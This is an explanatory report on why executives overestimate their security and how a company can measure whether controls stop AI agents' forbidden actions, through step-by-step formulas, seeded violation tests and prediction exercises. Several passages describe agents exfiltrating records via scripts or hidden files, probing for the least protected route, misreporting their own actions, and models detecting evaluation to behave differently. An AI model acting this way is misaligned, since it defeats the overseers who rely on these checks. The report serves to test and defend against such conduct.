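In *Perception deception*, Taylor, Brice and Robinson (2016) followed this process inside one organization and tested whether its executives were right. They spent six months interviewing 24 employees of First South Savings, a US financial institution with branches across a large city. They also read its policies and audit reports and inspected its offices after hours.

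The chief executive rated First South's security at eight out of ten, but acknowledged that this was more intuition than data. The other executives were similarly confident. They pointed to a strong IT department, good audit reports, and written policies, and said that First South had never had a breach, as far as they knew.

The audit reports were much weaker evidence than the executives thought. Auditors and federal examiners had sent the chief information officer a checklist and based their reports on the answers without confirming them. The reports therefore gave the executives First South's own account of its security in what looked like an outside opinion. The chief operating officer had sat in meetings where auditors listed weaknesses, some of them fairly critical, and still felt "pretty good".

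The policies gave a similar false comfort. Every employee certified each year that they had read and understood them, but nobody tested whether they had. The chief financial officer expected most employees to refuse to reveal their passwords. The researchers had an employee phone 60 colleagues, including managers and executives, claim to work for the IT department, and ask for their passwords. Ten calls went to voicemail, and all 50 people who answered gave their passwords.

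Some of the staff knew about other weaknesses, but the executives did not. IT employees often left dial-in modems switched on for their own convenience and never changed the passwords, so former employees could still get in. In other cases, nobody knew about the weakness. Employees put sensitive papers in a special can at their desks and thought that someone took them to the locked shredding bins every night. But the policy made the employees themselves responsible for that, and the cleaning crew was emptying the cans into the garbage.

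After hearing the results, the chief executive lowered the rating to three "on the people side". The two ratings aren't quite comparable, since the eight also covered technology. First South is only one institution, and its dial-in modems suggest the fieldwork was old even in 2016. But the insurance company could easily become confident in the same way, from signed policies, a questionnaire its own staff filled in, and a year without bad news.

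In First South's culture of honor and trust, checking on employees seemed unnecessary and possibly insulting, so the executives lacked information partly out of politeness. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan called the logic of confidence.

### What people at different levels report

The Cloud Security Alliance published figures in July 2026 that seem to show the same gap in many companies. According to Peri (2026), in *The Hidden Risks of the Agentic Enterprise*, 90% of executives were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools and 95% were confident that employees used AI responsibly, but 52% of employees had used AI tools without approval. All three figures come from Okta, where Peri is an executive. Okta also published the article first, so the Alliance's version is not independent confirmation.

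One of the findings changed between Okta's report and Peri's account of it. Okta reported that executives were confident employees used AI "responsibly". Peri adds that executives believed employees stayed "strictly within established corporate guidelines", which is a stronger belief and easier to contradict with the 52%.

The polling company Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries for Okta in March 2026. Okta does not say that the workers and executives had the same employers, so the survey can't show that any particular executive was wrong. The 52% of workers who reported using an AI tool without explicit approval is probably higher than it would be for employees in general, because all the workers surveyed had used AI in the previous three months. The question asked whether they had ever done this, so a single use of a chatbot two years ago would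 count. Because a company can see tools it hasn't approved, the 52% is better evidence against the executives' confidence that employees use AI responsibly than against their confidence that they can see which tools employees use.

Okta's comparison on policy is fairer because both groups answered the same question. Among executives, 65% thought their organization's AI policies were very clear, compared with 43% of workers. Okta describes the other 57% of workers as finding the policies unclear, hard to find or non-existent. But that figure covers everyone who did not choose "very clear", so it probably includes people who thought the policies were fairly clear.

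Several other vendors have compared answers by seniority. Heimdal (2026), which sells security software, surveyed 500 IT professionals in the United States and 500 in Britain. Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026) covers 1,201 IT and security professionals, half of them managers and half practitioners. Bitdefender also compared seniority levels in a 2025 survey about cyber risk in general. Sinch, a communications company, asked about AI systems that communicate with customers.

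| Survey | Statement | Senior group | Junior group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | AI policies are very clear | 65% | 43% |
| Heimdal, US | AI risk is under control | 29% | 7% |
| Heimdal, Britain | AI risk is under control | 18% | 11% |
| Bitdefender, 2026 | We have full visibility into employees' AI use | 57.8% | 45.9% |
| Bitdefender, 2025 | Very confident in managing cyber risk | 45% | 19% |
| Sinch, healthcare | Our AI guardrails are fully mature | 36% | 18% |

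The more senior group was more confident every time. That is fairly good evidence of a real pattern, although vendors may be less likely to publicize a survey that finds no gap. The size of the gap is uncertain. Heimdal calls both of its gaps statistically significant, but the British one would need two equal groups of about 190 people to pass the usual significance test, which is a lot for a sample of 500 spread over six levels of seniority.

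Heimdal and Sinch both describe these differences as existing inside the same organizations. But Heimdal reports only that it surveyed a general sample of IT professionals, so its executives and practitioners may well work for different companies. Executives in such samples may more often come from small companies, and some could be more confident because their companies have fewer AI systems to control.

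A gap also doesn't show which group is right. Practitioners deal with failures all day and may underestimate how much the controls prevent, but a Heimdal result suggests they are often closer to the truth. Among British teams with full visibility into AI use, 56% named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. Teams that see more seem to worry more, though worried teams may also have worked harder to get that visibility.

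Even among the American executives surveyed by Heimdal, only 29% said that AI risk was under control. In Okta's other survey, fewer than half of security executives were confident that they could identify all their agents. Not all senior people are complacent, then, and security executives may be much less complacent than chief executives.

Distance between the groups may cause part of the gap. *The information security digital divide between information security managers and users* reports, from surveys and interviews, that the two groups rarely interacted. Security managers mostly saw users as a threat and based their methods on unrealistic assumptions about them, while users saw themselves as an untapped resource. For the doctoral thesis *Information security governance*, Naik (2019) conducted interviews and then a survey, and also found that policymakers and employees perceived security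 differently. Tailoring a policy to its users changed how these perceptions related to behavior, and Naik concluded that it could improve compliance. At the insurance company, the policy's writers have not asked the claims analyst why colleagues build their own agents, though she may know.

### Optimism about one's own risk

Managers might overestimate their protection even if every report reached them intact. Optimism bias is people's tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed executives in charge of information systems and found this bias in their views of security risk. The bias was stronger when the executives compared themselves with more distant organizations, with which they shared less information.

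An earlier study by the same researchers, *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (2005), shows how such a survey works. They asked 248 employed business students to rate risks to information systems from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| Whose system | Average risk rating | Average rating of control over threats |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| A friend's | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| An average other person's | 4.8 | 4.1 |

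A group of students can't, on average, be safer than people just like them, even though any one student might be. However, the study didn't measure actual risk, and working business students may be more careful with computers than the "average other person" they had in mind. Someone can also rate their own risk below other people's and still overestimate both.

In a 2004 study cited by Rhee and colleagues, America Online and the National Cyber Security Alliance interviewed 329 computer users, then had technicians scan their computers. The users had underestimated how many viruses and spyware programs they had and overestimated how often they updated their protection.

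The students who felt most in control rated their own risk lower and other people's higher. The executives' bias in 2012 was also related to how controllable they thought the threats were. Writing an AI policy is a way of taking control, so the person who wrote it may feel safer even if no software enforces it. This is only a guess, because nobody in either study wrote a policy, but it would help explain why survey respondents seemed to judge their own agents more favorably than agents in general.

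### What a quiet quarter is worth

First South's executives felt safe partly because they knew of no breach. The insurance company's board hears "no incidents reported" every quarter and may feel safe for the same reason. How much these reports should reassure the board depends on how likely the company is to notice a violation.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of committing a serious violation in any given quarter, and the monitoring system never raises a false alarm. Out of 200 such quarters, 100 would have a violation. If the company has a 20% chance of detecting each one, it gets an alert in 20 quarters and no alert in the other 180. But 80 of those 180 quarters had a violation, so a quarter without an alert lowers the estimated risk only from 50% to about 44%.

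| Chance of detecting a violation | Quiet quarters out of 200 | Quiet quarters with a violation | Chance of a violation, given no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 44% |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 90% | 110 | 10 | 9% |

In general, if *p* is the chance of a violation and *d* the chance of detecting it:

chance of a violation, given no alert = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

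People who assume a high detection rate, *d*, without checking it can underestimate the chance that they missed a violation. A board that thinks its company detects 90% of violations will conclude from a quarter with no detected violations that there is only a 9% chance it missed one. If the company really detects 20%, the board should put that chance at 44%.

The board also needs to use its own *d*, which is lower than the monitoring system's. Suppose the system detects 90% of violations, but the analyst, the security manager and the security chief each pass reports upward only 70% of the time. The board then learns of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 31%, of violations. After a quarter without bad news, the chance that there was a violation is still 41%. Better monitoring would hardly help this board, because even perfect detection would lower that chance only to about 40%.

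A long period without detected violations can even be evidence that monitoring is poor. Suppose violations occur in half of all quarters, and a company considers it equally likely that its monitoring detects 20% or 90% of them. Four quarters in a row without a detection would happen about 66% of the time with the poor system and 9% of the time with the good one. After such a year, the company should be about 88% sure that it has the poor system. If violations might be much rarer, a year without detections is weaker evidence of poor monitoring.

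First South's chief executive understood this after seeing the results, and compared it to leaving a back door unlocked every night without incident until something eventually happens.

### Reasons not to find out

The insurance company could test whether its support agent can export records, but the people who would have to order the test may have little to gain from it. If the bank, a cyber insurer or a regulator asks only for a policy, a test is an extra cost and might produce a result the company doesn't want to report.

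A bad test result also creates a written record. If the engineer writes in March that the agent can send customer records by two other routes, and the records leak in June, the customers' lawyers can use the message to argue that the company knew. Without the message, the company could call the leak an unforeseen accident. An executive who expects to get the money for a repair still has good reason to order the test, but one who doesn't may prefer not to test, or may ask the engineer to discuss the result by phone.

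Ignorance is not always a legal defense. Under the law the government used against LOGZONE, a contractor can be liable for recklessly failing to check. There seems to be little direct evidence of how often executives avoid tests for legal reasons, and it would be hard to collect because those who do so are trying not to create a record.

The evidence is better for pressure to stay quiet after an incident. Among Bitdefender's respondents who had a security incident or breach in the past year, 55.2% said they were told to keep it confidential although they believed the authorities should know. The share was 42% in 2023. Managers reported this slightly more often than practitioners (56.8% versus 53.5%), so the pressure does not fall only on junior staff. Some respondents may have been wrong about what the law required. Still, when companies hide incidents, managers elsewhere hear about fewer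 of them and have less reason to doubt their own controls.

In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control (CIO Dive, 2026). They can at least control whether the company has a policy, how many people have signed it, and how many have finished the training. Reporting these things upward makes them look like they are doing their job.

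Some incentives encourage candor. A security chief who wants a larger budget has reason to describe the gaps in the controls in detail. Defense contractors became less sure of their scores as outside assessments approached.

### Mistaken belief and doubtful statements

When a director of the insurance company tells the bank that the insurer's AI policy protects customer records, the director may believe it, may know the claim is doubtful, or may have avoided asking. The statement "we have an AI policy" is true even if the bank takes it to mean much more.

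Surveys can't reliably separate these cases. Okta's survey was double-blinded, which should have made respondents less worried about embarrassing their employers, so their answers are probably closer to what they believe than a public statement would be. But an executive may defend the company out of habit even in an anonymous survey. The gaps between senior and junior staff's answers don't separate the cases either, because they would appear whether executives hadn't heard about the problems or had heard and were downplaying them.

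Taylor and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of a sincere mistake. First South's chief executive approved each phase of the research and was amazed by the results. Someone who knew how weak the security was would have had little reason to let researchers in. The IT employees did know about the modems, so First South had information that its chief executive lacked.

The HealthCare.gov case is harder to judge. The warning reportedly reached some senior officials, and lawmakers accused the administration and its contractors of withholding information. But an official who tells Congress that a project is on track may not have heard the warning. To show that an official knew a statement was doubtful, an investigator would need to know what that official had read or heard before making it.

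If the insurance company's directors are mistaken, the security chief could correct them by forwarding the engineer's original message. If they already know about the two other routes, forwarding it will change little, and the bank would do better to ask for a demonstration.

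## Measurements that would show how much protection a policy gives

A live demonstration in which the home insurance company's mail filter blocks an export of customer records would show the bank only that the filter can work. To find out how often its controls work, the company has to measure every step between an attempted export and a refusal.

### Multiplying the steps

A check stops a forbidden action if the company knows about the agent, the action reaches the check, the rule recognizes it, the check is in blocking mode, and the check is running. The chance that all five hold is a product:

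chance of a stop = *k* × *r* × *m* × *b* × *u*

Here *k* is the share of attempted exports that come from agents the company knows about, and *r* is the share of those that reach a check. The rule recognizes a share *m* of the attempts that reach a check. *b* is the share of recognized attempts that meet a check in blocking mode, and *u* is the share of those that arrive while the check is running. Each probability after the first is conditional, so it counts only attempts that met all the earlier conditions.

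Suppose the five values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.25

The company stops about 25% of unapproved exports. Yet all five numbers are at least 50%, and their average is 78%, so a director who saw them on a dashboard could easily believe that the company stops most unapproved exports.

The formula also shows where an improvement would help most. This is what happens if the company raises one number to 100% and the others stay the same:

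| Improvement | Exports stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The check never goes down | 25% |
| The rule recognizes every export | 28% |
| The company knows about every agent | 31% |
| Every action reaches a check | 36% |
| Every check is in blocking mode | 50% |

Switching every check to blocking would double the company's protection, whereas spending a year perfecting its detection rule would add three percentage points. But blocking would also stop some legitimate emails.

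Checks that aren't in blocking mode may still stop a few exports if they ask a manager for approval. If managers refuse only 13.6% of the time, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, *b* rises from 0.5 to about 0.57 and the total rises to 28%.

All five numbers refer to attempts, not agents. Suppose the company knows about 80 of its 100 agents, but the other 20 attempt unapproved exports three times as often. Then only 57% of attempts come from known agents, and the company stops 18% of attempted exports, not 25%. The formula can also underestimate protection, because it assumes that nothing stops an agent the company doesn't know about. If general filters on outgoing traffic stop 10% of the exports that unknown agents attempt, and those agents make a fifth of all attempts, the filters add two percentage points to the share stopped.

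### Why survey percentages can't fill in the formula

Multiplying the percentages in EMA's survey does not give the share of forbidden actions that companies stop, although published surveys seem to offer most of the numbers the formula needs. In that survey, 53% of organizations had a reliable agent inventory, 34.2% evaluated an agent's authorization when it attempted an action, and 32.2% could automatically contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. The product of these percentages, about 6%, is also not the share of companies with all three controls.

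Multiplying the three percentages would give the share of companies with all three controls only if the answers were unrelated. A company with a good inventory is probably more likely to have the other two controls. Based on the published totals, the share with all three could be as low as zero, or as high as 32% if every company that could contain an agent also had the other two.

Percentages from different surveys are even harder to combine, because the surveys asked different companies different questions. We can't use Okta's survey of security executives to learn whether the companies in Salt Security's survey knew about the agents they could interrupt.

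The formula needs the share of attempts, which a company can get only from its own systems. Even perfect survey data would give the share of companies instead, and a company that checks one agent in ten can give a pollster the same answer as a company that checks them all.

### A measure for each step

The insurance company could measure the five numbers like this:

| Number | Numerator | Denominator | Data source |
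|---|---|---|---|
| *k*: known agents | Outgoing agent actions by agents with a current inventory entry | All outgoing agent actions the company can find | Inventory, compared with network, login and cloud records |
| *r*: reaches a check | Test exports that appear in a check's log | All test exports that known agents attempt | Testers' own records, compared with the check's log |
| *m*: recognized | Test exports that the rule flags | Test exports that reach a check | The check's log |
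| *b*: blocking mode | Flagged test exports at checks set to refuse | All flagged test exports | The checks' settings on the day of the test |
| *u*: running | Agent actions sent while the check was running | All agent actions sent through blocking checks | Uptime records and the agents' logs |

The measure in the first row uses ordinary actions as a stand-in for forbidden ones, because nobody can directly count the forbidden actions of unknown agents. It also misses agents that appear in no record, so the company would have to adjust it using an estimation method such as capture–recapture.

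The denominator of *r* has to come from the testers' records, because the check's log contains only the exports that reached it. A company that relied on the log would always get 100%.

A "current" inventory entry should describe the agent that is running. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing a hash of each registered agent's definition. This short code changes if anyone edits the agent's prompt or tools. If the support agent's hash no longer matches the one in its entry, the entry describes an older version, and the agent's approval may no longer apply.

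Calculating coverage from a design document is much easier. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines a design coverage score as the share of listed findings that have at least one control to enforce, monitor or audit the behavior in question. An insurance company that logged every export and blocked none could score 100%. According to the paper, the score shows only whether a control exists for each finding, and testing is needed to see whether the control responds under attack.

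The company should also count how often its checks refuse legitimate actions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about robots, reports the rates of intercepted violations and false rejections. It also proposes measuring an "unsafe continuation rate". The tester starts the robot on a permitted task, changes the conditions (for example, a person walks into its workspace), and records whether the robot carries on. The insurance company could run a similar test by approving an export, withdrawing the approval while the agent is still compiling the spreadsheet, and checking whether the email is still sent.

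### Detection, evidence and shutdown

Four more measures show how well the company copes with the exports it doesn't stop.

| Measure | What to calculate | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Share of planted violations that a person recognizes within an hour, a day and a month | Testers' records and incident tickets |
| Time to contain | Time from recognition until the agent can no longer act | Account records, and attempts to use the agent's old keys |
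| Reconstruction | Share of sampled actions for which an analyst can name the agent, the person who made the request, the data and the approval | Logs, for actions sampled from the systems that agents changed |
| Shutdown drills | Share of drills in which every copy of the agent stops in time and leaves its work in a usable state | Drill records and checks on the affected systems |

Average detection time leaves out undetected violations, so it can look excellent at a company that misses most violations. The shares in the table avoid this problem because their denominators include undetected violations.

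To test whether a company can reconstruct an incident, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS (2026), recommends simulating one in an important part of the business and having analysts retrieve the evidence. It also advises companies to keep logs for at least as long as they typically take to detect a problem. If a company took 54 days to document a breach, as OpenAI may have done with the Medicare portal, and deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have no logs of the breach left to examine.

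AWS reports that customers improvise containment during incidents, and that killing an agent corrupts the systems that depend on its work. Suppose the insurance company stops its support agent after it has promised a customer a refund but before it has sent the request to the payments system. The customer will not get the money. A drill that stops a working agent can reveal this problem, which a meeting about how to stop it might miss.

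Such meetings, called tabletop exercises, are still a cheap way to find out whether anyone knows who is allowed to switch the agent off. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) says that few organizations are prepared to respond to AI failures. It comes from In-Q-Tel (IQT), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies and runs these exercises.

### How to run a seeded violation test

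In a seeded violation test, someone attempts a forbidden but harmless action to see whether the controls stop or detect it. Rahaman and colleagues used the same idea when they planted flaws in an online shop they had built. Testing agents takes more preparation, because an agent may behave differently each time and the company usually wants to know about its live systems.

The testers start with the written rules and choose more tests for the rules that protect against the worst harm. They should keep a separate list of rules that are too vague to test, so that nobody assumes those rules passed. They then draw agents at random from the inventory and from any agents found in network or expense records. If they test high-risk agents more often, they have to correct for this when they calculate an overall rate. For example, agents that account for half of the tests but only a tenth of real exports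 should count for a tenth of the result.

Each test needs a believable request and a way for data to leave the company. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on coding agents, sorts violations into three kinds. In a direct violation, the agent calls a tool to perform the forbidden action. In a script violation, it writes and runs a program that performs the action in another process. In a hidden violation, the action is in an auxiliary file whose starting point looks harmless. At the insurance company, the agent could attach the spreadsheet to an email, write and run a script that uploads it, or run a routine weekly report that someone has altered to send customer records outside the company.

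Whoever writes the tests should not know exactly what the checks look for. *ActPlane* kept its rules and every enforcement system hidden from the program that generated its tests. In *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for writing policies in a form that software can read, the test system instead reads the same policy file as the live agent. It feeds in synthetic requests and verifies that each rule to allow, refuse or escalate works and that the system keeps the required evidence. This is a good way to find a broken rule, but because the tests come from the same file, it could miss a route that the rule's author forgot. The insurance company therefore needs both kinds of test.

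The testers also have to make a successful violation harmless. They could add invented homeowners to the customer database and ask the agent to export only those records to an outside address that the testers control. The records should look real, since a filter might treat "Test Customer 1" differently. Someone also has to make sure the invented homeowners don't receive bills. The owner of each system should approve the tests in writing, and one person should be able to halt them at any time. If a violation can't be made harmless, as with deleting a live database, the testers should use a copy.

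An agent may refuse the request or never attempt the export. That is a good result, but it leaves the company's controls untested. The testers can record the refusal and then attempt the same export themselves from the agent's account to see whether the controls would have stopped the agent.

Testers should score each test by its effect, not by the agent's report, which may be wrong. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) used receipts from a local web server to check what agents had sent, and hashes of protected files to check whether agents had changed them. The insurance company can look in the testers' outside mailbox to see what the agent sent.

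Suppose the testers make 200 requests, with these results before they repeat any refused exports directly:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent declined | 40 |
| A check blocked the export | 40 |
| A manager refused the export | 6 |
| A manager approved the export | 34 |
| The records left and someone noticed | 16 |
| The records left and nobody noticed | 64 |

The agents attempted 160 exports, and the controls stopped 46 of them, or 29%. An organization could also report that controls "responded" to 96 of the 160, or 60%, by counting every approval request and alert. Or it could add the agents' own refusals to the 46 stopped exports and report that 43% of the 200 requests led to no export. All three figures are correct, but only the 29% shows how often the controls stop an export that an agent attempts. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* uses a similarly broad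 measure, "intervention", which includes approval steps as well as refusals, and warns readers not to interpret every intervention as a permanent rejection.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Now suppose the company fixes its controls, runs 300 new tests, and stops every export. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each export has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is:

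(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of a perfect result in *n* tests is 5%. At any higher failure rate, a perfect result would be less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 tests.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
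| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate can matter a lot. If agents attempted 2,000 unapproved exports a year, 20 would get through.

A small test with no failures is only weak evidence that a policy rarely fails. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that its policies prevented all the attacks in five scenarios, in some cases by asking a user to confirm. The attacks used 20 user prompts, and 20 independent tests with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

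The independence condition is hard to meet. If the insurance company's 300 tests are ten requests repeated 30 times each, and the result depends only on the request, then the company has only ten independent tests and the bound is 26%.

The bound also applies only to exports like the ones in the tests. Suppose all 300 tests use email attachments and the mail filter stops every one. The company can then be confident that fewer than 1% of such attachments get through. But if 40% of real exports go through file-sharing sites that nobody checks, at least 40% of all exports still succeed. Testers can reduce this problem by basing their requests on real tickets and covering each route roughly in proportion to its use, but they can't remove it because nobody has a full list of what agents might do.

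Teams that expect a test can also distort it, sometimes without meaning to. An engineer who knows that testing starts on Monday might check on Friday that every filter is running, which raises *u* for a week. A team that recognizes the invented homeowners might add their names to the filter. Agents may also notice a test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. Testers should therefore choose random dates, change the invented records often, and tell as few people as possible.

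A low failure rate for single attempts is also less reassuring if an agent can keep trying, because a capable agent may look for the least protected route. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organizations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and configuration errors.

### Asking managers to predict the results

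A company can measure overestimation directly by asking its managers to predict a test result in advance, then comparing their predictions with the actual result. The question should match the test exactly, for example, "Of every 100 attempts by our agents to send customer records outside without approval, how many will our controls stop before the records leave?"

Suppose three people had answered this before the first round of tests, in which the controls stopped 29% of attempts:

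| Person | Prediction | Test result | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 90% | 29% | 61 points |
| Security chief | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| Engineer | 35% | 29% | 6 points |

If the 160 attempts were independent, the test result has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 36%. The engineer's prediction is within that range, so the test doesn't show that the engineer was wrong. The director and the security chief were clearly wrong, and the gap between their answers and the engineer's suggests that the information exists in the company but isn't reaching them.

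The company could also ask for a prediction for each of the five steps. A director who gets all five numbers right but still expects the controls to stop 78% of exports has averaged them instead of multiplying them, and needs the formula explained. If a director thinks every check is in blocking mode, they need better information. Separate predictions for email, file sharing and scripts would show whether someone who predicted the overall rate correctly also knows where the gaps are.

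Managers should commit to their predictions after the testers have settled the design but before anyone sees a result. Some may predict low so that the result looks like a success, or so that they can ask for a larger budget. The company can discourage this by rewarding accurate predictions and keeping them out of budget decisions. It also has to stop managers from ordering repairs between their prediction and the test, because the test would then measure different controls from the ones they had in mind.

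A large company could use the same exercise to find out which documents cause overestimation. It could randomly give half of its managers the usual board summary and the other half the engineer's original message about the filter, then ask both groups for a prediction. If the first group overestimates by 50 points and the second by 10, the summary causes much of the overestimation.

This exercise would have been useful at First South Savings, where nobody had defined what the chief executive's rating of eight out of ten meant.

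### Existing tests and the state of NIST's standards

Companies already use parts of this method. Picus measures how often customers' defenses block simulated attacks, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands to see whether people would refuse them. *Policy Cards* proposes automated audits after each change to an agent, and further audits by internal teams or outside auditors while the agent is in use. An audit would compare the evidence the agent produced with the rules it was supposed to follow, and any violation would automatically trigger an incident report.

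But it is hard to find a published study that follows forbidden actions through the whole chain at a working company. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, found that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards. Each step appears in the literature, but few papers connect an organization's requirements to simulation, then to evidence from live systems, and then to records an auditor could use.

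Rao and colleagues based their report for NIST on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Workshop participants said there was a lack of standards for monitoring AI after deployment and that it was often unclear what to monitor. Some added that each use of AI needs its own metrics, which makes shared tools hard to build. Compliance monitoring, which checks whether a system follows rules and regulations, received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers.

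NIST started its work on agent standards recently and has not finished most of it. In February 2026 it set up the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent identity and security evaluations. It has also planned since 2025 to adapt its main catalog of security controls to AI. The project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. As of late October 2026, both were still proposals, and the only outline available for review covered predictive AI.

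Other NIST documents deal with parts of the problem. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a series on how systems should identify and authorize agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports the findings of a May workshop and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. NIST (2026) also published a draft classification of attacks on agents. A common vocabulary for attacks would help testers compare results, but they would still need to decide how many tests to run and what failure rate is acceptable.

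The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come closest to the tests described here. The agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, running drills, and working with independent outside evaluators. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that use such agents.

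The document defines an "SI control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises an organization's rules or controls. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if the agent's operator or an attacker directed it. If the insurance company used this definition for its incident count, it would probably leave out the spreadsheet of new customers, because a sales manager asked for it.

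### Cost and privacy

Discovering that protection is poor takes far fewer tests than proving that it is good. If the controls miss 75% of exports, ten independent tests will almost certainly reveal a failure, and the company can start repairs the same day. It needs hundreds of tests only when it thinks failures are rare and wants to confirm it. If each test takes 20 minutes to prepare, run and score, 300 tests would take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time.

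That may be reasonable for agents with access to the whole customer database but not for one that books meeting rooms. The company could save money by running a small automatic set after every change to an agent and the larger random sample once a quarter. The computing cost of the checks is probably minor, since one policy check took about 40 milliseconds in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. Staff are likely to be the larger expense, and participants in the NIST workshops also cited the difficulty of hiring and training qualified people.

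The tests can use invented homeowners instead of real customers, but other measurements require more intrusive records. The company could keep a copy of every email the support agent sent, but this would create a second collection of customer data that someone could steal. It could instead store only the time, the recipient and the account numbers the agent had opened. An analyst could then see that the agent had read 200 accounts before it wrote to the marketing firm, but not whether the email contained 40 pasted names. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle with this trade-off, and that privacy law and promises to customers can prevent companies from sharing logs with outsiders.

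Finding unknown agents raises a different privacy problem. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts and on their own devices, which the company can't see. The company could survey employees anonymously about this use, but inspecting their phones just to make the inventory more accurate would be hard to justify.

### How people could game the measures

A manager whose bonus depends on one of these numbers can often improve it without improving protection. The easiest way to stop 100% of unapproved exports is to block all outgoing email. Kaptein and colleagues point out this problem in their own framework, where a company tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget. A system that blocks every task stays within any budget but does no useful work. The company should always report the share of legitimate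 exports that went through next to the share of forbidden ones it stopped.

Time to detect is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the company detects ten violations, six after an hour and four after 60 days. The average is about 24 days. If the company stops searching its old logs, it will find only the first six, and the average will fall to one hour. Planted violations prevent this because the testers know how many violations they planted and when each one happened.

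A team can also improve its score by choosing what to test. It might drop difficult tests as "unrealistic", exclude an agent that is about to be replaced, or blame a failure on the test. To prevent this, the testers could publish their sampling plan inside the company before they start and explain every exclusion. They could also keep some tests hidden from the team. If the team stops 98% of the exports in familiar tests but only 60% in hidden ones, the familiar tests overstate how well its controls work.

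Tying bonuses to honest test results may still discourage testing. For at least the first year, the insurance company could judge managers on how quickly they repair the failures testers find, and only later on the failure rate. That would give the engineer a reason to tell the testers about the two routes around the mail filter.

### Who should run the tests

The engineer knows the filter's weak points better than any outsider and should help design the tests. But someone else should draw the sample and score the results, since the engineer would otherwise be grading their own work. An internal audit team could do this if it reports to the board and not to the security chief. To get evidence it can rely on, the bank should choose the tester, pay a fixed fee, and have a second team repeat some of the tests, much as in the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors.

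Outside testers have limits too. They need access to live systems, which creates a new risk, and they may not know the business well enough to recognize that sending an address to a roofer is normal. People also disagree about who is qualified. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), critics argue that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use more established cybersecurity firms. A cybersecurity firm may be better at finding ways around a mail filter, while a research group that studies agents may be better at working out which requests will lead an agent to try them.

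AI systems can run many more tests than people can, but an AI tester is an agent asked to break rules. The federal guidance therefore limits the use of AI testers to cases in which out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. It also cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring in their test environments because there is so much data. If the same model plans the insurance company's tests, monitors its agents and scores the results, it may miss the same kind of export all three times. A person should at least check the testers' outside mailbox and count the records that arrived.
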